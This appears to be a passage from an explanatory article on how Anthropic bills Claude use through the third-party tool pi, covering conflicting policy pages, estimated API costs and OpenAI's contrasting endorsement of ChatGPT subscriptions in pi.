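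In May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June and said that use through outside apps still counted toward subscription limits. But three weeks later a subscriber reported in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) that Claude use in pi was still billed as extra usage.

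Anthropic's current pages don't fully agree with each other:

- *Legal and compliance* bars outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications.
- *Log in to your Claude account* recommends an API key for outside tools. Anthropic may let paying subscribers use certain tools with their plan, but it can charge them separately for this.
- *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* still carries the June notice that outside apps draw on subscription limits.

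An API key is the only method that all three clearly allow, so a pi user should expect to pay API prices. Since 7 October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have included some monthly API credits. A pi user could presumably spend these, because pi accepts API keys.

The extra cost depends on how much someone uses Claude. A programmer who runs 20 jobs like the auth.ts repair a day, 22 days a month, would pay about $264 a month for Opus 5.5 through the API at 60 cents per job. If 95% of the input came from the cache, the bill would be closer to $114, about the price of the cheaper Max plan. Someone who uses up a plan's whole allowance would pay much more by switching to the API.

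OpenAI has taken the opposite approach. According to pi's *Providers* page, OpenAI officially endorses the use of ChatGPT subscriptions in pi. The software company Manifest reports that Sottiaux said pi and OpenCode together accounted for 10% of Codex traffic. Manifest also cites an OpenAI estimate that a $20 plan buys roughly $100 to $200 worth of tokens. However, it found little in OpenAI's terms of service to guarantee that the arrangement will last.
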